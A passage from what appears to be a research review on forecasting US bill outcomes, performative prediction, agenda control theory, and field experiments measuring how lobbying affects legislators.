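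FiscalNote's newer product, PolicyNote, estimates each bill's chance of reaching the floor in each chamber and of passing once there. The scores change as a bill moves or sits still, and customers can see earlier scores, according to the company's announcement, *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote* (Stowe, 2025). The announcement gives no accuracy figure, but customers could use the earlier scores to check the forecasts themselves. FiscalNote has also announced plans to enter political prediction markets (Breen, *FiscalNote Bets on Political Prediction Markets as New Frontier for Policy Intelligence*). Market prices for individual bills would give researchers a dated public forecast to compare with the company's own.

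Competitors offer similar products. LexisNexis' *How does the forecasting element work in Legislative Outlook* describes separate models for each stage and chamber, using more than 40 factors such as the sponsor's past success. Insight Engine's *Legislative forecasts explained* advertises details about "accuracy" but gives no figure. Only subscribers to its Pro service can see its forecasts.

535.fyi comes closest to a proper public test. Its stated plan is to score every forecast automatically, including those for bills that never get a vote, which will count as failures when the Congress ends in January 2027. No forecast had reached an outcome when the page went up in June 2026.

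Its tests on past Congresses, like the academic work, showed more skill at predicting members' votes (66% to 76%) than enactment (9% to 13%). Both ranges measure improvement over a base rate, which is easy to beat for votes because party explains so many of them.

The site's live results could also look better than they are because it scores the last forecast published before the event. That forecast may come the day before a vote, when much of the uncertainty has gone. Separate scores for forecasts made at introduction, after committee approval and a week before the vote would be more useful to someone deciding when to act.

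### How much of the error is chance

Even a perfect forecaster would make errors if chance affects what happens. Suppose 10 of 100 bills each have a true 30% chance of becoming law and the other 90 have a 1% chance. Someone who knows these exact chances should expect a Brier score of

(10 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.01 × 0.99) / 100 = 0.030

Someone who knows only the average chance, 3.9%, should expect a score of about 0.037. The perfect forecaster's skill is therefore 20%. Nay's 17% skill at introduction could be close to the highest possible or far below it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

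In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), which Nay cites on this problem, Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to separate the effects of chance from those of missing information. They predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with detailed data on users, content and past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation. In their simulations, much better prediction was possible in theory, but even slight uncertainty about the quality of the shared content lowered the limit considerably.

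That result does not give a limit for legislatures, because a post spreads through the separate choices of many users, while a few leaders can decide what happens to a bill and may know their plans weeks in advance. More of the error in predicting legislation could therefore come from information that exists but is private, such as a promise to a committee chair or a draft list of bills to attach to the defense act. The growth of hitchhiking probably makes this worse, since lawmakers assemble these large packages behind the scenes, as Volden and Wiseman note.

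The gains from later information do not measure how much of that information was known only privately when a bill was introduced, because some of what the bill's latest text reflects did not exist yet. For example, a model making predictions in January 2001 would have had to predict Senator Jeffords's change of party that May.

Researchers could estimate the value of private information by asking committee staff and lobbyists to forecast the same bills as a model, on the same day. If the insiders did better, the difference would be a minimum estimate of the model's avoidable error. If they did no better, chance might explain most of the error, or the insiders might be poor at turning what they know into probabilities. None of the studies in the table made this comparison.

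## What a forecast can and cannot say about changing an outcome

A lobbyist who learns that a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law will want to know how to raise that chance. The models described so far learn which kinds of bills pass, but their data do not show what would have happened to the same bill with a different sponsor, text or date.

### Predicting success without causing it

Bills with many cosponsors may pass more often even if adding cosponsors does nothing. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 bills have broad support and a 30% chance of passing, while the other 800 have a 2% chance. Adding cosponsors doesn't change the chances of either group, but members prefer to cosponsor bills with broad support.

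| Cosponsors | Bills with broad support | Other bills | Expected to pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 150 | 50 | 45 + 1 = 46 | 23% |
| Few | 50 | 750 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 4% |

A model given only cosponsor counts would correctly learn that bills with many cosponsors pass about six times as often as those with few. But if a lobbyist collected dozens of signatures for an unpopular bill, its chance of passing would stay at 2%.

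Some members may also cosponsor a bill because it is already advancing. In Nay's data, the median number of cosponsors was two at introduction and six in the latest records. Recruiting cosponsors might still help a bill, for instance by showing a committee chair that it has support, but these data are not enough to measure how much.

Wording raises the same problem. Among bills on health insurance and poverty, Nay found that "medicaid" was typical of failed bills in both chambers. Someone who wants to expand Medicaid can hardly leave the program out of the bill. Replacing the word with a synonym might raise the model's forecast, but members would still be voting on the same policy.

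Nay warns that the estimated effects are not causal. They also describe how the model behaves, because Nay compared the features of bills with the model's predictions and not with what Congress did.

Controlling for other features helps, but it can account only for features in the data. Congress enacted 4.3% of the House bills in Nay's data and 2.5% of the Senate bills, yet starting in the House lowered the forecast once Nay controlled for the other features. Adding another control, such as how much party leaders wanted each bill, could change the estimate again. Field experiments on lobbying avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which legislators to contact.

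### What an outsider can change

Manipulability is how far an outside actor can change a policy outcome. It depends partly on which relevant factors the actor can influence.

| Predictor | Can an outsider change it? | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Party control of the chamber | Hardly, since elections decide it | – |
| Committee seats and chairs | Hardly, since the parties assign them | – |
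| Progress through the chamber | Hardly, since chairs and party leaders decide it | – |
| Sponsor | Partly, by offering the draft to another member | Successful sponsors may choose bills that were likely to pass anyway |
| Cosponsors | Partly, by asking members to sign | The new signers may already have planned to vote yes |
| Timing | Partly, by asking the sponsor to wait or hurry | Well-prepared bills may simply arrive at certain times |
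| Wording | Partly, by supplying text | The new words may change the policy, or change nothing that members care about |

The strongest predictors are mostly the hardest to change. Majority-party sponsorship is a partial exception, because an advocate can look for a sponsor in the majority. A majority member may want changes to the bill in return, or may refuse because the party opposes the bill.

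An effective tactic for influencing a bill can still be a weak predictor of the bill's outcome. For example, if few people have tried the tactic, it will hardly affect a model's accuracy. The ranking of features in a forecasting model is therefore a poor guide to which tactics to try.

### Predictable outcomes and changeable ones

Suppose 230 of the 435 House members belong to a party that supports a bill, and they nearly always vote with their party. A forecaster can be almost certain that the bill will pass a floor vote because these members are so loyal, but their loyalty also makes their votes hard to change.

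Other predictable outcomes depend on very few people. 535.fyi expected the whistleblower bill to pass easily if it reached the House floor, but the bill will probably fail because it is unlikely to get there. House leaders could easily and greatly improve its prospects by scheduling a vote, but an outsider would first have to persuade them.

A forecast of 50% is just as hard to interpret. The deciding members may be open to persuasion, the result may depend on chance events such as an illness or a scandal, or the members may have made up their minds without the forecaster knowing. A model could give 50% in all three cases, but a lobbyist could persuade members only in the first.

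Even a close result does not prove that a few votes could have changed it. King and Zeckhauser (2003) argue in *Congressional Vote Options* that congressional leaders collect "if you need me" pledges from members who would rather vote the other way. The leaders call in just enough pledges to win or, if they cannot win, release those members and lose by a wide margin.

King and Zeckhauser examined the votes that the magazine Congressional Quarterly rated most important from 1975 to 1998. Narrow victories were much more common than narrow losses, and leaders lost by bigger margins than they won by, as the theory predicts. By the vote count, four members changing sides would have defeated the 2009 climate bill in the House, but leaders might have had other members ready to replace them.

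### A targeting example

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. Forty-eight members are sure to vote yes, 46 are sure to vote no, and six are undecided, each with a 50% chance of voting yes. The bill passes if at least three of the six support it.

If the six decide independently, they can vote in 64 equally likely combinations, and the bill passes in 42 of them. Its chance is 66%. A lobbyist who raises one member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 90% raises the bill's chance to 78%. The gain is

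gain = increase in the member's chance × chance that the member's vote is decisive

The member's vote is decisive when exactly two of the other five vote yes, which happens in 10 of 32 combinations. The gain is therefore 0.4 × 10/32 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the other five always vote together. If they vote yes, the bill gets at least 53 votes and passes. If they vote no, it gets at most 49 and fails. The bill's chance of passing is 50%, and persuading the sixth member does not change it.

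A model of individual votes would give each of the six members a 50% chance of voting yes in both cases, and could be perfectly calibrated. A lobbyist also needs to know which members vote together and why. If the five follow one colleague's lead, raising that colleague's chance of voting yes to 90% would raise the bill's chance of passing to 90%. But if all six respond to the same news or interest group, persuading one of them might not move the others. Past votes alone rarely distinguish these cases, because members can vote alike without influencing each other.

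Small errors in the count matter as well. If only 45 members are sure to vote yes and 49 are sure to vote no, the bill needs all six undecided votes. Its chance of passing is 1.6% if they decide independently, and persuading one of them raises it to only 2.8%. A model that predicts individual votes with 90% accuracy gets about ten members wrong in a chamber of 100, so its count could easily be off by three votes.

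Opponents can lobby too. In the independent case, if they respond by lowering another undecided member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 10%, the bill's chance of passing falls from 78% to 68%, just above where it began. A forecast based on past votes may reflect how opponents usually behave, but it cannot show how they would respond to a new campaign.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change what people do and make the forecast wrong. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, an action that can cause a change.

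The worry that a forecast can change what it predicts is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a widely trusted economic forecast would alter the economy it described. In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can.

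Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing if its opponents ignore it. The higher the published forecast, the harder they campaign, so that

actual chance = 0.8 − 0.6 × published forecast

Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing if no forecast is published, and publishing a forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 times the forecast. A private forecast of 80% would be right, but publishing it would cut the bill's chance to 32%. A published forecast of 50% would be right, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one published forecast will be right whenever the outcome responds to the published number without sudden jumps.

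Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If an advocacy group drops every bill with a forecast below 5%, nearly all of those bills may fail, and the forecasts will look accurate even if some could have passed with help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data a model helps produce do not contradict it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated predictions even when those predictions affect the outcomes, including when a small change in a prediction causes a large change in the outcome. The proof assumes that the forecaster can observe many cases in which people respond to forecasts in the same way. Legislatures may not meet this assumption, because they consider few major bills and their leaders and majorities change.

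Calibrated forecasts may also be useless. Suppose members treat a 50% forecast as a sign that a bill's outcome is undecided, and half of such bills pass, but they support any bill with a 100% forecast. A model that gave every bill 50% would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but would not distinguish one bill from another. If it gave every bill 100% instead, the forecast itself would make every bill pass, and the model would earn a perfect score of zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because a forecaster with enough influence can improve its accuracy by changing events instead of understanding them better.

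People can also change a bill to improve its forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes attempts to change a model's output by altering its input as little as possible. A drafter might add words that raise the bill's predicted chance of success. If many drafters did so, weak bills would contain those words too, and the words would stop predicting success.

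These papers do not measure how often forecasts have changed the outcomes of real bills. The effect is probably small for a forecast on a little-known website and larger for one that party leaders or major donors use to decide where to focus their effort.

### Control of the agenda

Someone who cannot change any member's opinion may still be able to change the result by choosing what members vote on and in what order. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when a decision involves several issues at once, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. There may even be an alternative that everyone prefers to the final policy.

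*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, W, X, Y and Z, where Z is the current policy. An agenda setter, such as a committee chair, chooses the proposals but does not vote.

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

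The setter first proposes Y, which beats Z with the votes of voters 2 and 3. Next, X beats Y with the support of voters 1 and 2. Finally, W beats X with the support of voters 1 and 3. The setter gets W, although all three voters prefer the original policy, Z.

This requires a lot of the setter and the voters. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions behind McKelvey's picture of an all-powerful setter:

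- The setter knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters respond even to tiny differences between proposals.
- Voters support whichever option they prefer in each vote, without planning ahead.
- The setter can choose any order, with the current policy entering first.
- The setter can make any number of proposals, however different from one another.

Feld and colleagues note that American and British procedure normally puts the current policy last in the voting order, so the winning proposal must beat it directly. In the example, only Y can beat the current policy, Z, so the setter could get no more than Y.

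They also show that moving policy toward the center of opinion is much easier than moving it away. The closer the members come to agreeing on where the center is, the more steps it takes to reach an extreme policy, and the more wildly the proposals have to jump back and forth.

Voters who plan ahead can limit the setter too. If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance, the best available result in the example is X. But Ali and colleagues show that a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote gets W again if there are at least three rounds. Voters 1 and 3 accept each step because they expect rejecting it to lead to X, which both like less than W.

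Voters 1 and 3 would both rather keep Z. They could do so by agreeing to reject every proposal, but voter 3 would be tempted to break the agreement when offered Y. Ali and colleagues do not settle how much voting blocs would weaken the setter. Disciplined parties could make a large difference, and in models of Congress, party seems to explain most votes.

Ali and colleagues use "manipulable" in a narrower sense than the one used here. They call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that if this condition holds, the setter can get that favorite, or come very close to it, with enough rounds. In their standard model, the condition almost always holds when a decision involves at least three separate issues. Adding local spending projects to a bill can also make a decision manipulable, because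 the setter can take benefits from a few members to win over the rest.

The result depends on a deadline. With no limit on the number of rounds, the setter in the example could get only Y, because voters would expect any move to X to lead to W. Predictable procedures can also concentrate power. Ali, Bernheim and Fan find in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that, in many bargaining models, the first proposer takes all the gains if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead.

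The person who sets a real agenda can have more options than these models allow. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) points out that agendas in Congress often differ from the standard type that theorists study. When all the common types are allowed, the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even if members vote strategically.

Chairs and party leaders hold this power, so a lobbyist would have to work through them. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that interest groups give larger campaign contributions to legislators with procedural authority, which is consistent with groups trying to do so.

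### How hard it is to compute a winning agenda

*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares how much computation it takes to find an agenda that makes a chosen proposal win under two common procedures. The amendment procedure, used in the US Congress and the UK Parliament, puts two options to a vote and matches the winner against the next option. The successive procedure, used in Germany, France and many other European countries, considers one option at a time and adopts it if a majority prefers it to everything still to come.

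The order can matter even when one option would beat every other in a direct vote. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C as follows:

- A, B, C
- B, A, C
- C, A, B

A beats both B and C by two votes to one. But if the successive procedure considers A first, A fails because only one voter ranks it first. B then beats C and wins. Under the amendment procedure, A would win in any order if everyone voted sincerely.

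Bredereck and colleagues found that a computer can efficiently find a winning order under both procedures, or show that none exists. For the successive procedure, their method builds the agenda from back to front. It places each rival ahead of enough other options that no majority prefers the rival to all of them.

They then applied their methods to 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They calculated the average share of losing options that some agenda could turn into winners:

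| Number of options | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Five or more | 8.1% | 3.5% |

These low rates are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which allows the setter to make new proposals anywhere in a range of policies, while the PrefLib tests only reordered a fixed list. If one option on the list beats each of the others, it wins under the amendment procedure in any order. The tests also assumed sincere voting and did not focus on legislators, whose parties and bargaining could make control easier or harder.

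Bredereck and colleagues also asked how many strategic voters someone would have to add to change the winner. They generated the agendas because PrefLib has none. With up to eight options, the smallest added group that could make any other option win averaged about 22% of the original electorate under the amendment procedure and 26% under the successive procedure.

*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) considers other tactics, such as persuading members to abstain or keeping proposals off the agenda. Computing which proposals to add or remove is easy under the amendment procedure but can be very hard under the successive procedure. Choosing which members to persuade to abstain can be very hard under both. This difficulty is weak protection against manipulation, however, because these are worst-case results, and Yang notes that computers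 often solve such problems quickly on realistic data.

Lack of information is a bigger obstacle. In slides on their model, Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and Bredereck and colleagues' efficient methods for controlling an agenda need every voter's complete ranking of the options. When some preferences are unknown, even working out whether an option could possibly win is NP-hard under both procedures, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

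The forecasting models in earlier sections estimate only whether a member will vote yes on one bill, while ranking four options requires six pairwise comparisons for each member. Errors also compound over several votes. If a setter has an 80% chance of winning each of three votes and the errors are independent, a plan that requires winning all three has about a 51% chance of working.

Bredereck and colleagues argue that historical voting records allow high-quality predictions of how members will vote. Kornilova and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested their models on later Congresses, even though the models only had to predict yes-or-no votes. Party leaders can get information more directly by asking their members what they would accept.

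## Measured effects of lobbying on legislators and laws

Field experiments can directly measure how much lobbying can sway legislators. Researchers randomly choose which legislators an advocate contacts, so any difference in behavior between those legislators and the rest that is too large to be due to chance must come from the contact.

### Calls and messages from constituents

In 2011, a coalition in Michigan campaigned for a bill that would make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole built into the campaign. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those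 who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The number of calls made no difference, and the effect did not vary detectably with a legislator's party or how competitive the district was. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few voters on most bills that a few calls are enough to influence their votes. The bill also got little media coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known or partisan issues.

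An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an even larger effect. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a summary of the evidence, legislators received about three messages each, and support for the bill rose by 20 points.

The effect of a call to a legislator may depend on who makes it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's own staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. If legislators respond because a voter has made an effort, messages that take almost no effort to produce, such as letters written by AI, may have less effect.

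A campaign also has to find voters who are willing to act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020) describes an experiment with 3,750 members of a group campaigning for health reform. Only 3.7% signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11.0% after an email that quoted their own past comments. In another experiment, with about 100,000 people, emails saying climate change threatened recipients' food or health made them more concerned but reduced petition signatures by 15% and 13%. A campaign that chose its message by polling could therefore have had fewer people contact their legislators.

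### Polls and policy briefings

Information can also change votes. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) reanalyzed the data, found evidence that legislators had shared the results with colleagues, and estimated that the total effect was twice as large as first reported.

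A lobbyist could use accurate polls only where the public already agrees with the client, because such polls push legislators toward what their voters want. Legislators may also ignore the information. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated outreach, only 11% opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

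In-person briefings reached far more legislators. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked with a staff member of a state legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. The staffer briefed each of 76 House members on four bills drawn at random from a list of 16, and met 74 of them in person. The briefings covered the problem each bill addressed, its cost and the changes it would make to the law.

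Each member was briefed on some bills and not others, so Zelizer could compare 1,216 member-bill pairs. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from 1.1 to 9.6 points.

The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to cosponsor the same sponsor's other bills. They roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, among members with an average record of cosponsoring those bills, but made little difference among members who rarely cosponsored them.

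The only evidence on votes in Zelizer's briefing experiment comes from one bill with a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but support was still about 17 points lower among briefed members than among unbriefed members, 93% of whom voted for the bill. This evidence is weak because the standard error is 9 points and Zelizer singled out the bill after the fact.

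### Meetings for donors

Lobbyists usually need a meeting to make their case. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get better meetings. To build support for a bill to ban a chemical, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 US House members from the same party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. Each email asked for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's members from the district.

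Everyone the group planned to bring had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three with similar members and randomly chose one office in each set to receive an email that called the visitors "active political donors". The other two offices received emails that called the visitors "concerned constituents".

| Most senior person at the meeting | Emails mentioning constituents (127 offices) | Emails mentioning donors (64 offices) |
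|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, but over three times as likely to get one with a senior official. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though its exact size is much less certain because it comes from comparing eight offices with three. For meetings with members of Congress themselves, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 7% of the time.

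The change to the email was small and did not suggest that the visitors had given money to the member they wanted to see. A large donor who knows the member personally might get much better access. However, offices may have read the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

The experiment provides very little evidence about whether access changes policy. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine of the members cosponsored it during the study, the same share of each group. Some of those nine members' offices had never answered the email.

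### Requests from lobbyists

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed members in person. An in-house lobbyist for a private college lobbied in the next two, and the president of an association of colleges lobbied in the fourth. The last column shows the estimated effect in percentage points, with its standard error in parentheses.

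| Experiment | Legislators | Contact | Measure of support | Not lobbied | Lobbied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Briefings on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | Emailed research on two budget items | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Northern state, 2017 | 206 | The same, by email and mail | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
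| Northern state, 2018 | 196 | Email about student aid | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the first three experiments make an increase of more than about three points unlikely. A smaller increase is possible, and could be large relative to how rarely legislators tweeted about these programs. The fourth experiment adds little, because even if the email had persuaded 3% of legislators to tweet, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that none of the 96 who received it did so.

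In the 2016 and 2017 tests in the northern state, every legislator was asked to tweet, and only the research sheet was assigned at random. The tests therefore measure the effect of adding the research sheet to the request, but not any effect of the request itself.

The southern experiment also included the staffer from Zelizer's study, who gave other members the same information as the veteran. Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, 10 percentage points more than without a briefing. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. But by chance, the staffer's list included more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the data do not clearly show that the staffer did better than the lobbyist or had any effect. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better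 evidence that staff briefings work.

Where lobbying takes place may also matter. *Social Lobbying*, a 2022 article by Christian Grose and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The firm asked to meet one group in their offices and another in a restaurant, and requested no meetings with the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

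*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own account in Good Authority, reports that support for the policy was over 25 percentage points higher among legislators reached in a social setting than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points, probably because that figure includes legislators who declined the restaurant invitation.

The social meetings worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. This experiment and Zelizer's both suggest that lobbying mostly prompts likely supporters to speak up, which can help build a coalition but changes few votes if those legislators would have voted yes anyway.

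### Why the results differ

The experiments measure different outcomes, and an effect on one may not carry over to another. A meeting takes half an hour of an office's time and a tweet takes even less, while a vote can anger a party leader or a donor.

The bills also differ from those that attract the most lobbying. The Michigan bill was unfamiliar and not clearly partisan. No registered lobbyist in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so the briefings had little competition. Dozens of colleges were already meeting legislators about student aid during the 2018 experiment in the northern state, so one more email may have added nothing. Camp and colleagues argue that parties, lobbyists, voters and the media all press legislators to take positions, and that they cannot all have large, independent effects.

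Small samples make both large effects and null results hard to interpret. Michigan has 148 state legislators. Suppose researchers arranged calls to half of them, and 80% of the others voted yes. The standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points, so the estimated effect would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If the calls raised support by 5 points, the researchers would find a significant effect only about 12% of the time, and their estimate would then be more than twice the true effect.

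If researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, the published effects will be too large on average. The 12- and 20-point effects that Bergan found could therefore be overestimates, even if constituent contact does work. Camp and colleagues published four null results together, which helps reduce this bias, but they tested information from lobbyists, not calls from voters.

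Comparing lobbied legislators with others can underestimate the effect of lobbying if legislators influence each other. Zelizer (2019) argues in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* that one member's new position can lead others to follow, in which case lobbying also influences some members of the comparison group.

Small effects can still change the outcome of a close vote. In the earlier example, a bill that needed three of six undecided members had a 66% chance of passing if they decided independently. Raising every undecided member's chance of voting yes by 12 points, as in Michigan, would increase the bill's chance to 85%, and a 3-point rise would increase it to 71%, though neither increase would help if leaders never brought the bill to a vote.

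### Lobbying in the public record

Studies of real lobbying campaigns can cover many more issues than experiments can, but lobbyists choose their targets, and Kalla and Broockman point out that this can bias the results in either direction. Donations to like-minded legislators can seem to buy support, while donations to doubtful ones can seem useless even when they work. Kalla and Broockman cite a review that found over 75% of research on campaign finance to be inconclusive or contradictory.

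In a 2009 study, Baumgartner and colleagues followed lobbying on a sample of issues and found a strong tendency for policy to stay the same. This fits how Congress works, since a bill's supporters have to win at every stage, while its opponents only have to stop it once. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin that show which groups took positions on each bill. It found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, and that lobbying against a bill was an especially strong predictor.

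Groups may oppose bills that are already likely to fail, which would exaggerate their apparent effect. They may also save their effort for bills that are likely to pass, which would hide it. Few legislatures publish records of which bills groups support or oppose. At the federal level, groups do not have to report which legislators they lobbied.

Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in ten states with public opinion. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, and their own ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinion did. The study found no reliable link between voting with the district and competitive elections, media attention or party pressure. If votes depend mainly on who holds the seat, one more phone call or briefing will usually have little effect on them.

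In *Loaded Chambers*, Donohue, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) see much more influence in state gun laws. All twelve states where at least 90% of people support universal background checks have adopted them. Of the 36 states where support is between 80% and 90%, only eight have. Donohue and colleagues call the patterns in gun laws "unequivocal evidence" that organized interests drive policy.

The gap between polls and laws shows that majority support is often not enough to pass a bill, but not why. Republican legislators might oppose background checks out of conviction, or because the voters who care most about guns dominate their primaries. Gun groups may have helped create both conditions, but comparing laws with polls cannot isolate their influence.

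### Detecting lobbying in texts

Researchers can use machine learning to search for traces of lobbying in far more documents than people could read. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) looked for members of the 2014–2019 Parliament who expressed the same views as particular interest groups. They downloaded documents from the websites of groups in the EU's lobbying register and trained a classifier to identify position papers, which set out what a group wants from a law. This produced 48,970 papers from 2,558 groups.

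ChatGPT shortened each paper and each of the members' 51,432 speeches to three or four sentences. Suresh and colleagues also used about 89,000 amendments from the War of Words data. For each one, they asked a language model to write a sentence that a lobbyist seeking that change might have written.

Another program turned each summary into a vector of 384 numbers, much as Nay's model did for single words. The score for a member and an interest group was the similarity of their two closest texts. Similar texts can still contain opposing positions. For example, a speech supporting the Privacy Shield, an agreement on transferring data to the United States, closely matched a position paper opposing it. The researchers therefore added a model to detect contradictions between texts and discarded contradictory pairs.

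No official list shows which groups influenced which members, so Suresh and colleagues checked their scores against two substitutes. The first was a set of 8,754 member-group pairs in which one had retweeted the other. The second was 1,365 pairs that had held a publicly declared meeting in the next term.

| Method | AUC for retweets | AUC for meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.53 | 0.55 |
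| Number of texts each side wrote (best version) | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Similar speeches and papers | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| The same, without contradictions | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The content of the texts clearly improves predictions, but for meetings, counting how much each side wrote predicts nearly as well. Active members and active groups are likely to meet whatever their views.

The method also produces many false alarms. At the threshold that Suresh and colleagues chose, it finds 32.5% of the retweet pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. They found Twitter accounts for 666 members and 1,676 groups, or over a million possible pairs. If those rates hold for all of these pairs, the method flags about 58,000, of which about 2,800, or one in twenty, had retweeted each other. Some of the other flagged pairs may share views even though they never retweeted each other.

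Even a correct match shows only agreement. A member may have held the view for years, the group may have copied the member, or both may have reacted to the same event. The score also doesn't account for which text came first. Environmental and social groups matched mostly with the left, and technology and agricultural groups with the right. Shared ideology alone would produce this pattern. Suresh and colleagues warn against treating a match as proof of influence. They published results only for groups of members, to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

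Slobozhan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognize which bills had been lobbied. A classifier can do this by learning which subjects attract lobbyists, so even high accuracy would not show that lobbying had changed a bill's text or outcome.

Copied text is better evidence of where a law came from. Interest groups write model bills, which legislators can introduce in several states with few changes. Two bills that share long passages almost certainly have a common source, and the dates can show which came first. But copying doesn't prove that the group changed policy, because a sponsor who already wanted the law may have used the model bill to save work. To measure the group's effect, researchers would need to know what the state would have passed without it.

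### Persuading members or shaping the bill

This evidence could mean that outsiders pay a lot for little influence. Lobbyists' research did not change legislators' public positions, ideology explains most votes, and existing policy usually stays in place. The larger effects are on little-known bills or on actions that take little effort, such as tweets.

Interest groups spend more than $3 billion a year lobbying Congress, which suggests they expect results. But the efforts of opposing groups may cancel each other out, and a company may pay a lobbyist mainly to warn it about new bills or to prevent losses.

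Alternatively, lobbying may work mainly at stages these experiments do not cover. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists contacted legislators after the bills had largely been written. A lobbyist might have more success earlier, by suggesting a bill, supplying its text or persuading a committee chair to take it up. Obscure provisions could be easier still to influence, because a lobbyist who wants a clause in a thousand-page package may need to convince only the few people drafting it. The final vote will not show who supported the clause.

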